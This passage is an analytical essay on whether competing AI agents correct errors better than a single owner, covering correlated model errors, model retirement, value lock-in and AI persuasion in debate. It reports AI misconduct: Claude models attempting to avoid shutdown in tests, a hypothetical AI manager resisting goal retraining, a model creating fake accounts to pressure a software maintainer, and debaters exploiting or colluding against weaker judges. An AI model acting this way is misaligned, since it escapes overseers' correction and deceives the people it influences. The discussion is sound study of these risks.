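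People also persist with failing projects out of pride, or to protect their careers. The owner of a group of AI agents could avoid this by asking a fresh instance, with no memory of approving the project, whether to continue. The fresh instance would still find that spending $60 million would return $80 million, so the laboratory would need a way to commit itself to stopping. If the fresh instance is a copy of the one that approved the project, it may also like the project for the same mistaken reasons.

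### Two screeners

In 1986 the economists Raaj Sah and Joseph Stiglitz worked out the value of a second opinion. Suppose one screener accepts 60% of good projects and 30% of bad ones, and a second screener has the same record but makes mistakes independently of the first.

If two screeners each independently approve 60% of good projects and 30% of bad ones, the share that goes ahead depends on whether one approval is enough. In what Sah and Stiglitz called a polyarchy, either screener can approve a project, as when an inventor who fails with one investor can go to another. Both screeners reject 16% of good projects (0.4 × 0.4), so 84% go ahead, as do 51% of bad ones (1 − 0.7 × 0.7). In a hierarchy, both screeners must approve, so 36% of good projects (0.6 × 0.6) and 9% of bad ones (0.3 × 0.3) go ahead.

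Which structure is better depends on how much bad projects lose. With 50 good projects that each gain $1 million and 50 bad ones that each lose $1 million, the polyarchy makes $16.5 million, a single screener $15 million and the hierarchy $13.5 million. If each bad project loses $2 million instead, the polyarchy loses $9 million, the single screener breaks even and the hierarchy makes $9 million. The polyarchy is therefore better when failures are small, while the hierarchy might be better for an economy that tests dangerous technologies.

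If the two screeners are identical copies that always give the same answer, both arrangements accept 60% of good projects and 30% of bad ones. The second screener adds nothing. Cases in between follow a standard formula, which Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, use to study how often two AI models make the same mistake. If each screener accepts a project with probability p, and ρ is the correlation between their decisions on projects of that kind, the probability that both accept is

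p² + ρp(1 − p).

With a correlation of 0.4, the second screener has 60% of the effect that an independent one would have, in a polyarchy or a hierarchy and on good or bad projects:

| Share of projects accepted | Independent | Correlation of 0.4 | Identical copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Either can approve: good projects | 84% | 74% | 60% |
| Either can approve: bad projects | 51% | 43% | 30% |
| Both must approve: good projects | 36% | 46% | 60% |
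| Both must approve: bad projects | 9% | 17% | 30% |

A single owner could set up a polyarchy by giving two independent teams their own budgets. But if head office keeps a veto, and judges projects as accurately as each team does, only 50% of good projects and 15% of bad ones get through. To keep the advantage of a polyarchy, the owner has to let teams fund projects it would have rejected, a freedom that separate investors already have.

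### How alike the models are

Whether AI agents could act as independent screeners depends on how much their mistakes overlap. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared 71 models on 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. In another set of 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%. Errors overlapped more between models from the same company, and also between more accurate models, even when they came from different companies.

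Kim and colleagues also simulated a job market that resembles a large polyarchy. Each firm used a language model to rank applicants for the same job, and interviewed the top quarter. If 20 firms had chosen at random, only about 0.3% of applicants would have received no interviews. When each firm used a randomly chosen language model, about 20% received none. Some of these rejections are correct, since good judges would also agree to turn down weak applicants. But an applicant whom the models wrongly undervalued would gain little from applying to more firms.

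Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested nine models from seven competing companies on 1,000 questions about whether one sentence follows from another, with the majority view of 100 people as the right answer. If k judges have an average error correlation of φ, they carry about as much information as

k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

independent judges. The average correlation was 0.391, so the nine judges were worth about 2.2. Their majority was right 72.0% of the time, barely better than the best single judge at 71.8%, while independent judges with the same records would have reached about 94%. Kohli estimated that panels of ten people were worth between 4.0 and 5.8 independent votes on this and two similar tests, although that estimate treats the people as interchangeable.

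The two judges with the most similar errors came from different companies, Anthropic and Google, so separate ownership did not make these judges independent. The models are much less capable than those of late 2026, but Kim and colleagues found that more accurate models tend to share more errors, so there is little reason to expect newer ones to differ more.

Models also tend to produce similar ideas, though how similar is disputed. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) collected 50 answers from each of more than 70 models to each of 100 open-ended requests. On a standard measure of similarity in meaning, answers from different models to the same request averaged between 0.71 and 0.82, while unrelated answers score between 0.1 and 0.2. Two models produced the same motto for a self-help page, word for word.

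In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) replied that answers to the same request are bound to score as similar on this measure. Pairs of answers that expressed different ideas still typically scored about 0.7, and between 20% and 32% of them scored above 0.8, compared with 61% of all same-request pairs in one of Jiang and colleagues' tests. So some convergence remains, but much less than the original comparison suggested. Of 750 metaphors for time that Schaeffer and colleagues collected from 15 newer models, 80.5% compared it to a river. That comparison is at least as old as Heraclitus, and nobody has yet measured how often people would make it.

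### Making models differ on purpose

An owner who asks for more variety may get only a little more. Schaeffer and colleagues told the models to write as a poet known for startling images, or to avoid the metaphor that most language models would choose. Among the answers they could classify, the share with the most common idea fell from 48% to about 35%. But the effective number of different ideas rose only from 3.3 to 4.0, which could be due to chance.

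Simple changes do even less to vary models' errors of judgement. In Kohli's tests, rewording the instructions or making the models' answers more random left the nine judges worth about 2.2 votes, and asking them to reason step by step reduced this to 1.9. Gorbett and colleagues tested 15 open models and found that pairing models from different families lowered the correlation between their errors from 0.36 to 0.26. The share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9% under one method of reading their internal states, and rose from 8.4% to 8.9% under another. Much of the overlap comes from each model's own error rate, so choosing a more accurate partner can help more than choosing a more unusual one.

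*When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) found that mixing models helped only if they were about equally good. In one test, combining answers from different models of similar quality did about 2.7 percentage points better than combining repeated answers from the best one. When the models were unequal, a majority vote among three did worse on average than the best of them alone, because the two weaker models could outvote it.

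The potential gain is much larger when somebody can recognise the right answer. Chen gave 67 models from 21 providers 330 mathematics problems. The best model solved 83.6% of them, while 94.8% were solved by at least one model. A checker that could spot a correct solution would therefore add about 11 percentage points to the best model's score, and one owner could run both the models and the checker. That owner would still need models that fail on different problems. The 21 providers produced theirs without coordinating, while a singleton would have to fund that variety deliberately, including models it expected to be second-best.

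Most of the gain from trying many models disappears without a way to check their answers. On a mixed set of questions, Chen tested four automatic methods of choosing which of 15 models to trust, and none captured more than a tenth of the possible improvement. The proof assistant Lean can check a proof in minutes, but there is no comparable test for a new product until customers have tried it.

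## Death, succession and the correction of errors

Even after someone finds a better theory or product, people still have to give up the worse one, and those who have built careers on it may refuse. One defence of competition is that it doesn't need their consent, because when competitors die or go out of business, their mistakes disappear too.

The physicist Max Planck wrote that a new scientific truth wins "because its opponents eventually die" and a new generation grows up with it. The economist Joseph Schumpeter described growth as "creative destruction", in which new technologies replace old ones. *Thomas Jefferson to James Madison*, a letter of 1789, argues that no generation has the right to bind the next. Jefferson used a French table of deaths to calculate that half of the adults alive at any moment would be dead in 18 years and 8 months. He rounded this to 19 years and concluded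 that every law, constitution and public debt should lapse after that time, since most of the adults who had agreed to it would be dead.

### People, positions and ideas

Suppose a professor holds a mistaken theory about the cause of a disease. She might die, lose her laboratory and her influence over grants, or change her mind after reading the results of a new trial. Patients need doctors to stop relying on the theory. Her death won't achieve that if her students go on teaching it, and it isn't necessary if she changes her mind.

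The philosopher Karl Popper thought that people could let their theories die in their place. An animal with a wrong belief about predators may die because of it, but a scientist can write a belief down, test it and drop it. *Innovation by Displacement* (2025) summarises Popper's account of science as one in which new theories arise by disproving older ones. Agents that never die could correct themselves as well as mortal ones if Popper was right, but might keep their first ideas for ever if Planck was.

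### When a leading scientist dies

Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin (2019), in *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?*, tested Planck's claim in the life sciences. Of the 12,935 elite researchers in their sample, 452 had died between 1975 and 2003 while still active, at a median age of 61. They identified 3,076 narrow subfields by using an algorithm that compares keywords, titles and abstracts to find papers on the same subjects as each scientist's recent work.

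For comparison, they looked for papers from the same journal and year whose senior author was another leading scientist, still alive and of similar age. The papers also had to have similar numbers of authors and citations. This produced 31,142 comparison subfields, which show roughly what would have happened without the death.

Relative to the comparison group, the scientist's former co-authors published 20.7% less in the subfield after the death, while everybody else published 8.6% more. Within five years, the newcomers' extra papers had made up for the co-authors' decline. The newcomers' output of papers in the top 1% by citations rose by about 38%, while their output in the bottom quarter did not grow.

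Most of the newcomers came from other subfields and were not necessarily young, so they were hardly Planck's new generation. The effect was also small and uncertain when the scientist who died was old, which suggests that the loss of a position mattered more than the death of an ageing mind. The dead scientists had rarely controlled access directly. Only three of the 452 had recently sat on the panels that award federal health grants, and another three had edited journals. Azoulay and colleagues suggest that outsiders didn't want to challenge somebody so eminent. But death removes a person and a position at the same time, so the study can't fully separate the two effects.

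The study also does not show that science as a whole sped up. The newcomers published no more in total than before, so they had moved effort from other subjects. Their papers mostly added new ideas without overturning the old ones. Azoulay and colleagues did not examine whether the dead scientists had been wrong, and they note that earlier research found little support for the idea that established scientists are slower to accept revolutionary theories.

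A much larger study, published in *Science* in May 2026, seems more favourable to Planck. *New research shows scientific innovation narrows as scientists age* (Steimer, 2026) reports that the study covered 12.5 million scholars and found that the work they cite gets about a month older with each year of their careers. Older scientists also wrote fewer "disruptive" papers, meaning papers that later authors cite without citing the earlier work behind them.

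Larrègue and Gingras (2026), in *The disruption index does not measure scientific innovation*, point out that a paper can count as disruptive on the basis of only three later papers. They found that by this measure the most disruptive countries in the data were Iraq and Nigeria, where more than half of all papers qualified. These results are unlikely to reflect scientific revolutions.

*The Longevity of Innovation* (Lin, Risha and colleagues, 2026), which shares two authors with the *Science* study, uses the same index but reaches a more hopeful result. It covers 87,419 scientists with careers of at least 40 years. Those who kept moving into new fields were about as disruptive late in their careers as specialists were at the start, although they published fewer papers each year. If the index measures anything useful, scientists' ideas don't have to become fixed over a long career.

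### Firms that last and products that don't

Something similar seems to be true of firms. In *How Destructive is Innovation?* (2019), Garcia-Macia, Hsieh and Klenow used data on all private nonfarm American businesses from 1983 to 2013 to estimate the sources of productivity growth. They inferred that most growth came from established firms, because firms less than five years old employed only a modest share of workers. They also estimated that most growth came from improving existing kinds of product. NBER's *Does Creative Destruction Really Drive Economic Growth?* (2017), a summary of an earlier version of the paper, adds that established firms' improvements to their own products appeared to matter more than creative destruction by start-ups.

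So a firm usually drops an old version of its product and carries on, much as Popper's scientist drops a theory. The estimates show who made the improvements but not why. Arrow's replacement effect suggests that established firms might have improved their products much less without the threat of newcomers.

### How AI models retire

AI agents needn't die, but developers retrain, replace and retire them. Anthropic retired Claude Opus 3 on January 5, 2026, the first time it had taken a model through its full retirement process. Anthropic's *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3* attributes its model retirements to the cost and complexity of keeping old models available. A model can therefore lose its position without having made any particular mistake.

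The model itself survives retirement. Haggstrom's *On model weight preservation* quotes Anthropic's promise of November 2025 to keep the weights of every publicly released model, and of models in significant internal use, for at least as long as the company exists. Anthropic also interviews models about their retirement. It reports that in a pilot, Claude Sonnet 3.6 was generally neutral about being retired but asked for a standard interview process and more support for users who had grown attached to particular models. The company then introduced a standard interview and published a support page.

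The Decoder's *Anthropic can't stop humanizing its AI models* reports that Opus 3 remained available as an exception and that Anthropic made no similar promise for later models. Mowshowitz wrote at the time, in *Anthropic Commits To Model Weight Preservation*, that the original pledge went beyond anything he had seen at other labs.

How well removal corrects errors depends on who does the removing:

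- **A developer** can withdraw a model without its consent, and can act on faults that customers never notice. But it can only fix what it recognises as a fault. It also trains the replacement, often with similar data and methods, so the new model may make the same mistakes.
- **A rival** can take a model's customers even if the developer denies that anything is wrong. This only works for faults that customers can see. In Anthropic's office market, people with the weaker model got worse deals and rated them as just as fair.
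- **The agent itself** may know about an error before anybody else does. Whether it will correct the error depends on what kind of error it is.

Suppose an owner wants a bakery to sell healthy bread, but has accidentally trained its AI manager to care only about sales. The manager will welcome evidence that rye sells badly, because a false belief about rye would reduce sales. If the owner proposes retraining it to care about health, it will also judge that proposal by its effect on sales, so it will probably object. An agent that readily corrects its beliefs can therefore still resist having its goals corrected. It might accept new goals if it was unsure of its own, or if it cared about deferring to its owner. The Decoder reports that some Claude models tried to avoid shutdown in tests, and that this was a major reason for Anthropic's policy.

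Saved versions make some errors much easier to reverse. If an update makes a model worse, the developer can restore the previous version, while a government can't restore a minister who has aged or changed his mind. But a saved version could also return an AI ruler to power with the same aims, skills and memories it had on the day it lost power. By contrast, when the English monarchy returned in 1660, eleven years after the execution of Charles I, the new king was his son, a different man with different advisers.

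Deleting the file would prevent this, unless someone had hidden another copy. It would also destroy evidence of what went wrong, and perhaps a version that someone later needed.

### The lock-in argument

Lock-in is a state in which values or institutions become fixed for a very long time, whether or not they are mistaken. *What is lock-in?* includes in its survey a narrower definition by the physicist Jess Riedel, who limits the term to a singleton run by AGI with values that don't change.

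Human regimes have trouble lasting because rulers need successors and officials, and each new generation may want something else. In *AGI and lock-in*, Lukas Finnveden, Riedel and Carl Shulman argue that AGI would make it technically feasible to preserve almost any set of values, and to build institutions that competently pursued them for at least millions of years, and plausibly trillions. The argument needs roughly four premises:

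1. AGI could do all the work that a regime needs, including running its courts and army, so the regime wouldn't depend on new generations of people.
2. Digital storage could preserve a detailed statement of values, or a whole mind that held them, without any change.
3. AI systems could go on applying those values correctly in new situations.
4. The regime could become powerful enough to survive rivals, rebellions and natural disasters.

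The premise about storage is the easiest to defend. Suppose nine archives each hold a copy of a document, and in any year each copy has a one-in-a-thousand chance of damage to a particular sentence. Once a year the archives compare their copies and restore the version that most of them hold. They lose the sentence only if at least five copies fail in the same year. There are 126 ways to choose five copies out of nine, so the chance in any given year is about 126 × (1/1,000)⁵, or one in eight trillion. This assumes that the copies fail independently, but a war or a computer virus could damage all nine at once.

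Applying the values is harder than preserving them. People can preserve every word of a constitution and still disagree about what it means. A regime could try to avoid such disagreements by storing its founder's mind and asking it about each new case, but somebody would have to explain the case to it. If Jefferson could come back to rule on whether freedom of the press covers a chatbot, his answer would depend a lot on who had described chatbots to him.

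An agent has to keep learning or it will become out of date, but centuries of learning may gradually change its aims. The regime could let its workers learn and have a frozen copy of the original agent inspect them. That copy would have to judge agents far more capable than itself.

A common objection to the lock-in argument is that developers can't yet give a model exactly the values they choose. Founders are therefore less likely to lock in the values they intended, but agents with accidental goals might preserve those goals just as carefully. The objection is stronger if advanced AIs turn out to have no stable goals. *Value lock-in notes* (Riedel, 2021) makes its claim about lock-in conditional on AGI being stable and goal-oriented.

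The premise about power fails if independent rivals remain strong enough to overturn the regime, although rivals could also lock in a treaty together. Even if lock-in is feasible, it may not be likely. Founders who thought they might be wrong could preserve a procedure for changing their values rather than the values themselves. They would still have to decide whether to let later agents change the procedure.

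### Substitutes for death

Death removes even a king who can cancel elections, and nobody has to enforce it. Any artificial substitute needs somebody with the power to impose it on agents who might prefer to stay, so it is most likely to work if people set it up before those agents control the means of enforcing it.

Jefferson proposed that a law expire once most of the adults alive when it passed had died. This method doesn't work for agents that never die. New agents could eventually outnumber the old ones, but if they were copies of the old ones, they would probably vote the same way.

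His reason for preferring expiry to repeal still applies, however. He wrote that a majority may want to repeal a law and fail because factions, bribery and unequal representation get in the way. If the law expires, its supporters have to win a new vote to keep it, and the same obstacles work against them.

In *James Madison to Thomas Jefferson*, Madison replied in 1790 that a government with a fixed end date might leave a period with no government. Property would lose value as the date approached, and shrewd and enterprising people would gain an unfair advantage. He also thought the living owe something for the improvements the dead have left them, so some debts should outlast the people who took them on.

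AI agents could perhaps negotiate a new constitution in hours, which would shorten the gap. But Madison's point about shrewdness becomes more serious, since an agent that never dies could spend decades preparing for each deadline. Madison accepted that the principle could be useful in particular cases. For instance, an AI agent's authority over a power grid could expire without everybody's property rights expiring too.

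**Term limits** take away a person's position and leave the person alone. Until the end of 1993, American universities could similarly make tenured professors retire at 70. The National Academies' *Ending Mandatory Retirement for Tenured Faculty* (1991) explains that they were due to lose that right then. HR Dive reports that the change reduced openings for new professors at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology by 19%.

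The change may also have made research more old-fashioned, but this is less certain. The *Science* study found that American scientists began citing older work than British scientists afterwards. Larrègue and Gingras reply that the difference was statistically significant only in 1998 and 1999, when it was about 0.3 years.

A term limit for AI agents has to define who counts as the same officeholder. If one instance steps down and a copy takes over, nothing has changed. A ban on successors with identical weights would be easy to evade with a little retraining, so the rule might have to exclude every model from the same developer. Allies can also preserve the old order after a leader is gone. Azoulay and colleagues found that, among the most eminent scientists, a death led to about 14% more work from outsiders when few of the scientist's co-authors sat on grant panels. They found no sign of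 an increase when more of the co-authors did, though that estimate is very imprecise.

A scheduled review every few years avoids Madison's gap, because the existing arrangement continues unless the reviewers reject it. But this means it doesn't solve Jefferson's problem, since incumbents only have to delay a decision. Saved models make reviews more informative, because reviewers could give the current model and its predecessors the same cases and compare the results, which is impossible with past governments. The reviewers would need to be independent of the current model, as copies of it would tend to miss its mistakes.

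**Reserved resources.** A society could set aside some of its computing power for agents with no connection to the incumbents, so that a new approach could start without the incumbents' approval. Incumbents may try to claim the reserve. Times Higher Education's *Retirement planning* describes how the US National Institutes of Health planned extra grants for younger scientists, and established researchers with small laboratories complained that they would lose out. In December 2017 the agency signalled that the money would go instead to researchers of any age whose laboratories were at risk of closing. A year later it still hadn't settled the policy.

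## Free debate when persuaders are better than their audience

Reviewers or voters can correct an error only if somebody persuades them that it is one. Defenders of free debate expect truth to have the advantage in persuading them. In *Areopagitica*, a pamphlet of 1644 against the licensing of printing, the poet John Milton asked who had ever known truth to lose "in a free and open encounter". John Stuart Mill was more careful in *On Liberty* (1859). He called it a pleasant falsehood that truth always triumphs over persecution, and claimed only that people tend to rediscover a suppressed truth until it reappears at a time when it can survive.

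In *Abrams v. United States* (1919), the Supreme Court upheld the convictions of Russian immigrants who had distributed leaflets against American intervention in Russia. Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes dissented, comparing debate to trade and writing that the best test of a belief's truth is whether it can "get itself accepted in the competition of the market". Shiffrin's *Marketplace of Ideas* traces the "marketplace of ideas" argument in American free speech law to this dissent. Milton expected truth to win because it was true, but a persuader who could get any belief accepted could make a false one pass Holmes's test.

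Mill also made a weaker claim, which doesn't depend on true beliefs winning debates. He argued that people who never hear a belief challenged forget the reasons for it, so that even a true belief becomes "a dead dogma".

The stronger claim, that truth tends to win, has four premises:

1. Truth has some persuasive advantage, for instance because more evidence supports it.
2. The speakers are roughly matched in skill and resources.
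3. Listeners can judge what they hear.
4. The number of voices roughly reflects the number of minds behind them.

These premises often fail even when all the speakers are human. Schauer points out in *Facts and the First Amendment* that demonstrably false beliefs, such as the belief that astrology is accurate, thrive where speech is free. He adds that the classic defences of free speech since Milton hardly dealt with false statements of fact.

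Goldman and Cox (1996), in *Speech, Truth, and the Free Market for Ideas*, object that competitive markets maximise the supply of what people will pay for, which may not be truth. If readers prefer horoscopes to astronomy, perfect competition will give them better and cheaper horoscopes. Buyers also can't inspect information in advance, and may be unable to judge it afterwards. For example, someone who reads a report from a distant country may never learn whether it was true.

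### When opponents can show evidence

Courts also rely on competing speakers, but each side gets a turn and the evidence has to meet certain standards. *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties* (Milgrom and Roberts, 1986) analyzes when this kind of competition succeeds. In its model, speakers can show or withhold evidence that the listener can check.

Suppose a town council has to decide whether a bridge is safe. The builder wants the council to say yes, and a rival firm wants it to say no. Both firms have all the inspection results and can withhold any of them, but neither can forge them. The builder will show every result that favours the bridge and the rival every result that counts against it, so the council will see them all. The council doesn't need to know what to ask for, or even notice that each firm is leaving things out.

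Without the rival, a shrewd council could still learn the truth by assuming any missing result was bad, but a trusting council might approve a dangerous bridge. Competition can therefore make up for a listener's lack of sophistication. Milgrom and Roberts found that this works if the speakers' interests are sufficiently opposed, or if the listener wants to do what is best for the speakers. Otherwise, competition isn't generally enough for an unsophisticated listener.

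Competing speakers may reveal too little if each has evidence only about itself. *Competition in Persuasion* (Gentzkow and Kamenica 2011) gives an example with two drug companies. Each drug has a 20% chance of working well for any given patient, and each company chooses whether to let patients find out if its own drug suits them. Half the patients always buy whichever drug looks better, and the other half buy only if a drug will probably work.

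| | Company B stays silent | Company B reveals |
|---|---|---|
| **Company A stays silent** | A sells to 25%, B to 25% | A sells to 40%, B to 20% |
| **Company A reveals** | A sells to 20%, B to 40% | A sells to 34%, B to 34% |

Each drug company sells more by withholding its results, whatever the other does, so patients learn nothing. If the two companies colluded, both would publish their results. Competition would inform patients if each company could also publish results about the other's drug. AI developers are in a similar position, since each can test its own unreleased models but not its rivals'.

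*Multi-Sender Disclosure with Costs* (Kartik, Lee and Suen, 2026) shows that when disclosure is costly, adding a second speaker makes the first reveal less. The first speaker expects the second one's evidence to move the listener towards the truth anyway, so it gains less from disclosing more. The listener can end up worse off, even if the two speakers want opposite things. If disclosure is free, the second speaker doesn't affect what the first reveals, and the listener gets more evidence. AI agents that can sort through documents with little effort would lower these costs, but Kartik and colleagues also found that, with several speakers, a partial fall in costs can leave the listener worse off.

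Finally, Gentzkow and Kamenica assume that nobody can drown out other speakers with useless messages. If the builder sends the council 40,000 pages the night before the vote, the council may never find the one result that shows the bridge is unsafe.

### Evidence against skill

Most debates include claims that listeners can't check, which gives skilled speakers an advantage. Suppose the evidence on some question favours the truth by 3 to 1, and a listener starts out neutral. If she weighs the evidence correctly, she will think the truth three times as likely as the falsehood. Now suppose the advocate for the falsehood is skilled enough to multiply the odds in his favour by 5. The listener will then favour the falsehood by 5 to 3, giving the truth a probability of 37.5%.

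If the advocate for the truth were equally skilled, the two multipliers would cancel and the listener would end at 3 to 1 odds in favor of the truth. Debate can therefore still favor the truth when speakers are very persuasive, as long as both sides are equally skilled. The same arithmetic applies to values that spread by persuasion.

A longer debate might not help. If the skilled advocate gets his factor of 5 only once, a second independent piece of evidence of the same strength puts the truth ahead by 9 to 5. But if he can distort every piece by that factor, each new piece of evidence for the truth makes the listener more confident in the falsehood, which leads by 25 to 9 after two pieces and by 125 to 27 after three.

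### How persuasive AI is

In an early experiment, *On the Conversational Persuasiveness of Large Language Models* (2024), 820 people debated online against another person or GPT-4. When GPT-4 had personal information about the people it debated, their odds of agreeing more with it afterwards were 81.7% higher than for people who debated a human. Without that information, the odds were 21.3% higher, a difference that could be due to chance.

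Personal information mattered much less in a larger study. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, had 76,977 British adults talk to one of 19 models about one of 707 political issues. On a 100-point scale of agreement, personalisation added less than half a point on average. Instructing the model to supply facts and evidence moved people by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 when the model was simply told to be persuasive. A month after conversations with GPT-4o, between 36% and 42% of the effect remained.

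This persuasiveness came with lower accuracy. For one version of GPT-4o, 62% of claims were accurate when its instructions emphasised information, compared with 78% under other instructions. With the most persuasive combination of model, training and instructions, about 30% of claims were inaccurate, compared with an average of 16%. Telling one model to fabricate information did not make it more persuasive, so the false claims seem to have been a by-product of making so many claims.

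Earlier comparisons with human persuaders had mixed results. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025) cites some studies where AI did at least as well as people and others where it did worse, and attributes much of the variation to context. *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (Liu, Salvi and colleagues, 2025) found that AI could be more persuasive than people who had a financial incentive to persuade.

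The strongest evidence comes from Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, who ran 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who chose the issues, did about eight hours of paid research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. AI still beat every group:

| Human persuaders | Average change in listeners' views | AI's lead |
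|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 4.7 points | 8.2 points |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 points | 5.6 points |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 points | 5.9 points |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 points | 4.6 points |

The debaters then spent about eight hours practising against the AI and studying what it would have said in their place. They improved by about one point, which could be due to chance. The AI normally wrote 294 words almost instantly, while debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54. When the researchers held it to human speed and length, it did no better than the coached debaters, and it made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of about 37.

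The listeners were poor judges of whether those claims were accurate. The share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate had almost no correlation (0.05) with whether listeners felt that the persuader had lied or made things up. Across groups of persuaders, the total number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims.

Among people who started out opposed to a policy, 48% supported it after talking to AI, compared with 24% to 34% after talking to the human groups. The odds of support were therefore roughly 1.8 to 2.9 times as high with AI, a smaller advantage than the factor of 5 in the example above. Evidence favoring the correct answer by 3 to 1 would just about outweigh it. The comparison is rough because policy questions often have no correct answer, and the models tested are older than the best ones of late 2026.

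Most of the effect also fades. Five to ten months later, AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' from 7.3 points to 0.4, which was too small to detect. In a separate test, AI raised donations to Save the Children by about 21p out of a £1 bonus, and professional canvassers raised them by about 7p, but neither affected a new donation decision about four and a half months later. However, an AI persuader could easily talk to the same person again every week.

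Whether speakers stay evenly matched depends on who has these systems. In the 2025 study, extra training made a small model that anyone can download about as persuasive as a version of GPT-4o, so the advantage may not be limited to a few rich campaigns. But Hackenburg and colleagues warn that even if both sides have the best AI, its suppliers could influence the contest by deciding which positions their models will argue for.

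### When AIs argue against each other

Nobody presented the other side in these political persuasion experiments, so they don't show how AI persuaders would do in open debate, but a separate line of research does. In 2018 Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed that people could supervise AIs more capable than themselves by having two of them argue for opposite answers while a weaker judge chooses between the answers. Researchers usually compare this with "consultancy", in which a single AI adviser argues for an answer that is wrong half the time. *Confirmation bias* (2025) describes an earlier study in which stronger advisers made judges less accurate, because the judges agreed with them more often.

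Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, asked 68 people to judge claims about COVID-19 with the help of either a debate between GPT-4o debaters or a single GPT-4o adviser. Half the judges held mainstream views about the disease and half were sceptics. Accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1% after a debate, but fell slightly with a single adviser, from 61.4% to 60.0%. Judges with mainstream views switched from a right answer to a wrong one in 8.6% of debate sessions, compared with 22.9% of sessions with the single adviser. Sceptics became more accurate with both, and the difference between the two improvements could be due to chance.

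*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) tested people on obscure scientific and technological topics, after making sure that about half began with a mistaken general belief. The debaters, two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, could cite scientific sources, which brings the study close to the conditions of Milgrom and Roberts. Debate raised accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, while a single adviser made no significant difference. However, the debate group started lower, so some of its gain may be a return towards the average, and 57.6% is still not much better than the 50% expected from guessing.

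Accuracy rose from 45.8% to 65.3% when groups of people heard a debate and then voted, with more confident people's votes counting for more. Discussing the debate with each other made almost no difference.

### One speaker with many voices

People often judge a claim partly by how many others believe it. Suppose ten commenters say that a proposal is dangerous, and a listener who starts at even odds thinks each commenter is right 60% of the time. If the commenters' mistakes are independent, each comment multiplies the odds that the proposal is dangerous by 1.5, and all ten raise them to about 58 to 1. If one person wrote all ten comments, the odds are only 1.5 to 1.

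People have always been able to write under false names, but writing ten convincing characters used to take a lot of work. An AI agent can write a thousand very cheaply. Hackenburg and colleagues cite reports that political campaigns and covert influence operations already use AI to hold text conversations with voters. In October 2026, the UK AI Security Institute reported that, in a test that July, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer of a real software project.

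A website could limit the number of accounts by requiring proof that each belongs to a different person, but a million people could still ask the same model what to write. The requirement would also exclude any independent AI with something useful to say. A site that allowed one account per AI model would still overcount independent opinions, since Kohli's nine models were equivalent to only about two independent judges. Listeners could ignore how many accounts agree and look only at the arguments, but they rely on those counts because they don't have time to check every argument.

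### When the listeners are AIs too

An AI listener can read as fast as an AI persuader writes. A person might give up after checking three or four claims, but an agent could look up all 37 before replying. In principle, this would remove AI persuaders' speed advantage and make it much harder to drown out other speakers.

In practice, AI judges don't always check the work themselves. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026), a strong model answered programming problems and logic puzzles, a critic argued for or against each answer, and a weaker model judged the answer. The critic helped the judge in three of five combinations of models, mainly by stopping it from accepting wrong answers. In the other two, the critic was no better than the judge at spotting errors. The judge also checked the work much less often once a critic had spoken, and treated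 the critic's opinion as testimony. Further rounds of argument made no measurable difference, so a single independent critique gave most of the benefit.

Carro and colleagues also had mixed results with AI judges. Debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4% but lowered that of a small open model, Gemma-3-4B, from 72.3% to 47.5%. In panels of seven copies of one model, some of them instructed to hold a false belief, judges tended to follow the majority. Judges in the minority abandoned a right answer 16.5% of the time and corrected a wrong one 8.6% of the time. In panels that mixed different models, the figures were 11.1% and 27.8%. Adding more copies did not significantly improve accuracy. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) suggests that discussion can mislead AI judges because a confident speaker can win over better-informed ones and because the group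 may fix on whichever argument comes up first.

AI listeners are also vulnerable in a way people aren't, because they can be copied. A persuader who obtained a copy of the listener could privately test thousands of arguments on it and use whichever worked best. The same argument would probably work on every other copy. Carro and colleagues cite a training experiment in which debaters learned to exploit a weaker AI judge, which is a slower way of doing the same thing. A panel of different models would be harder to rehearse against, especially if the persuader didn't know which models were on it.

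AI listeners could protect themselves better by insisting on arguments they can verify. Skill in presentation doesn't affect a program that checks every step of a proof. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) describes formal versions of debate in which an efficient algorithm can catch a dishonest speaker using only a few human judgments. But these guarantees don't cover every debate, and *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (2025) warns that advanced debaters might work together to deceive the judge.

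### AI advisers for people

People could also use AI advisers to check what persuaders tell them, and there is some evidence that this would help. *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024) reports that conversations with GPT-4 reduced people's belief in their own conspiracy theories by about 21%, and the effect lasted at least two months. But Hackenburg and colleagues also cite an experiment in which AI persuaded people to adopt conspiracy theories, so an adviser that can correct false beliefs can probably also create them.

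The value of a single adviser depends on its accuracy and loyalty. In the COVID-19 study by Rahman and colleagues, only 49.3% of judges who began with the right answer still held it after the adviser argued for the wrong one. Users may also struggle to recognise a bad adviser, as people with the weaker model did in Anthropic's office market.

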